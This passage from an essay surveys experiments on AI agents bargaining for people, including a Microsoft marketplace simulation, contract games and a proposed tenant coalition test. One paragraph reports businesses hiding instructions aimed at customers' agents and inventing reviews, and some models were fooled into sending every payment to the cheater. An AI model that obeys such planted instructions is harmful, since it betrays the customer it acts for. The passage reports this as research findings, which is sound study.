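Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's older argument that people can gain an advantage by sending a negotiator whose incentives differ from their own. For instance, a negotiator who can't accept less than a certain price may force the other side to give way. But a company can give its agent a similar limit. If the factory's agent refuses to take less than $2.8 million and the residents' agent refuses to pay more than $2.2 million, the pollution continues and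 both sides lose a deal they would have liked. The agents in Liang and Xu's study also knew how patient the other side was supposed to be, but a real company might not believe that the residents' agent is that patient.

### Large markets and coalitions

Markets with thousands of agents create other difficulties. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors through businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the system gave them the three most suitable businesses to choose from.

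The agents did worse when they had more choice. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% for one model and by 65% for another. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses. They also tended to accept the first offer, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A company dealing with them could profit more from answering quickly than from improving its terms.

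Some of the businesses tried to cheat by inventing awards and customer reviews, or by hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. These tricks worked on several models, some of which sent every payment to the dishonest business, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may be harder to fool. But if most of the 10,000 residents used the same model, a factory that found a successful trick could use it on everyone who used that model.

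The customers in Bansal and colleagues' market were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real people would have noticed these mistakes. Each agent shopped for only one customer, and the agents never combined their orders to demand a lower price.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested a situation more like that of a citizen whom a company no longer needs. Two agents use coloured chips to move across a board. On half of the boards, one agent can reach the goal alone, while the other needs chips from its opponent. The agents handled these unequal boards poorly. The researchers then let them sign contracts that the game's software enforced, including one in which an agent promised some of its final points in return for help. These contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. But the weaker agent still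 needed something to offer, and a citizen dealing with her government has no one who can make both sides keep their word.

No published experiment appears to have shown AI agents forming a coalition of citizens and winning a concession from a company or government. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AIs bargain and reach compromises, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Krier suggests starting with small matters, such as office temperature or chores in a shared flat. Those trials could show whether people trust their agents, but they would not test bargaining with a more powerful party, because flatmates are roughly equal and already have to get along.

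A rent dispute would be a harder test. Researchers could give agents to 100 tenants of the same landlord and a stronger agent to the landlord, and let him make private offers to individual tenants. They could see how many tenants stayed in the coalition, what rent each tenant paid, and whether those with worse deals realised it. The tenants would need the power to withhold their rent, because a landlord who knew that their agents could only talk would have little reason to lower it.
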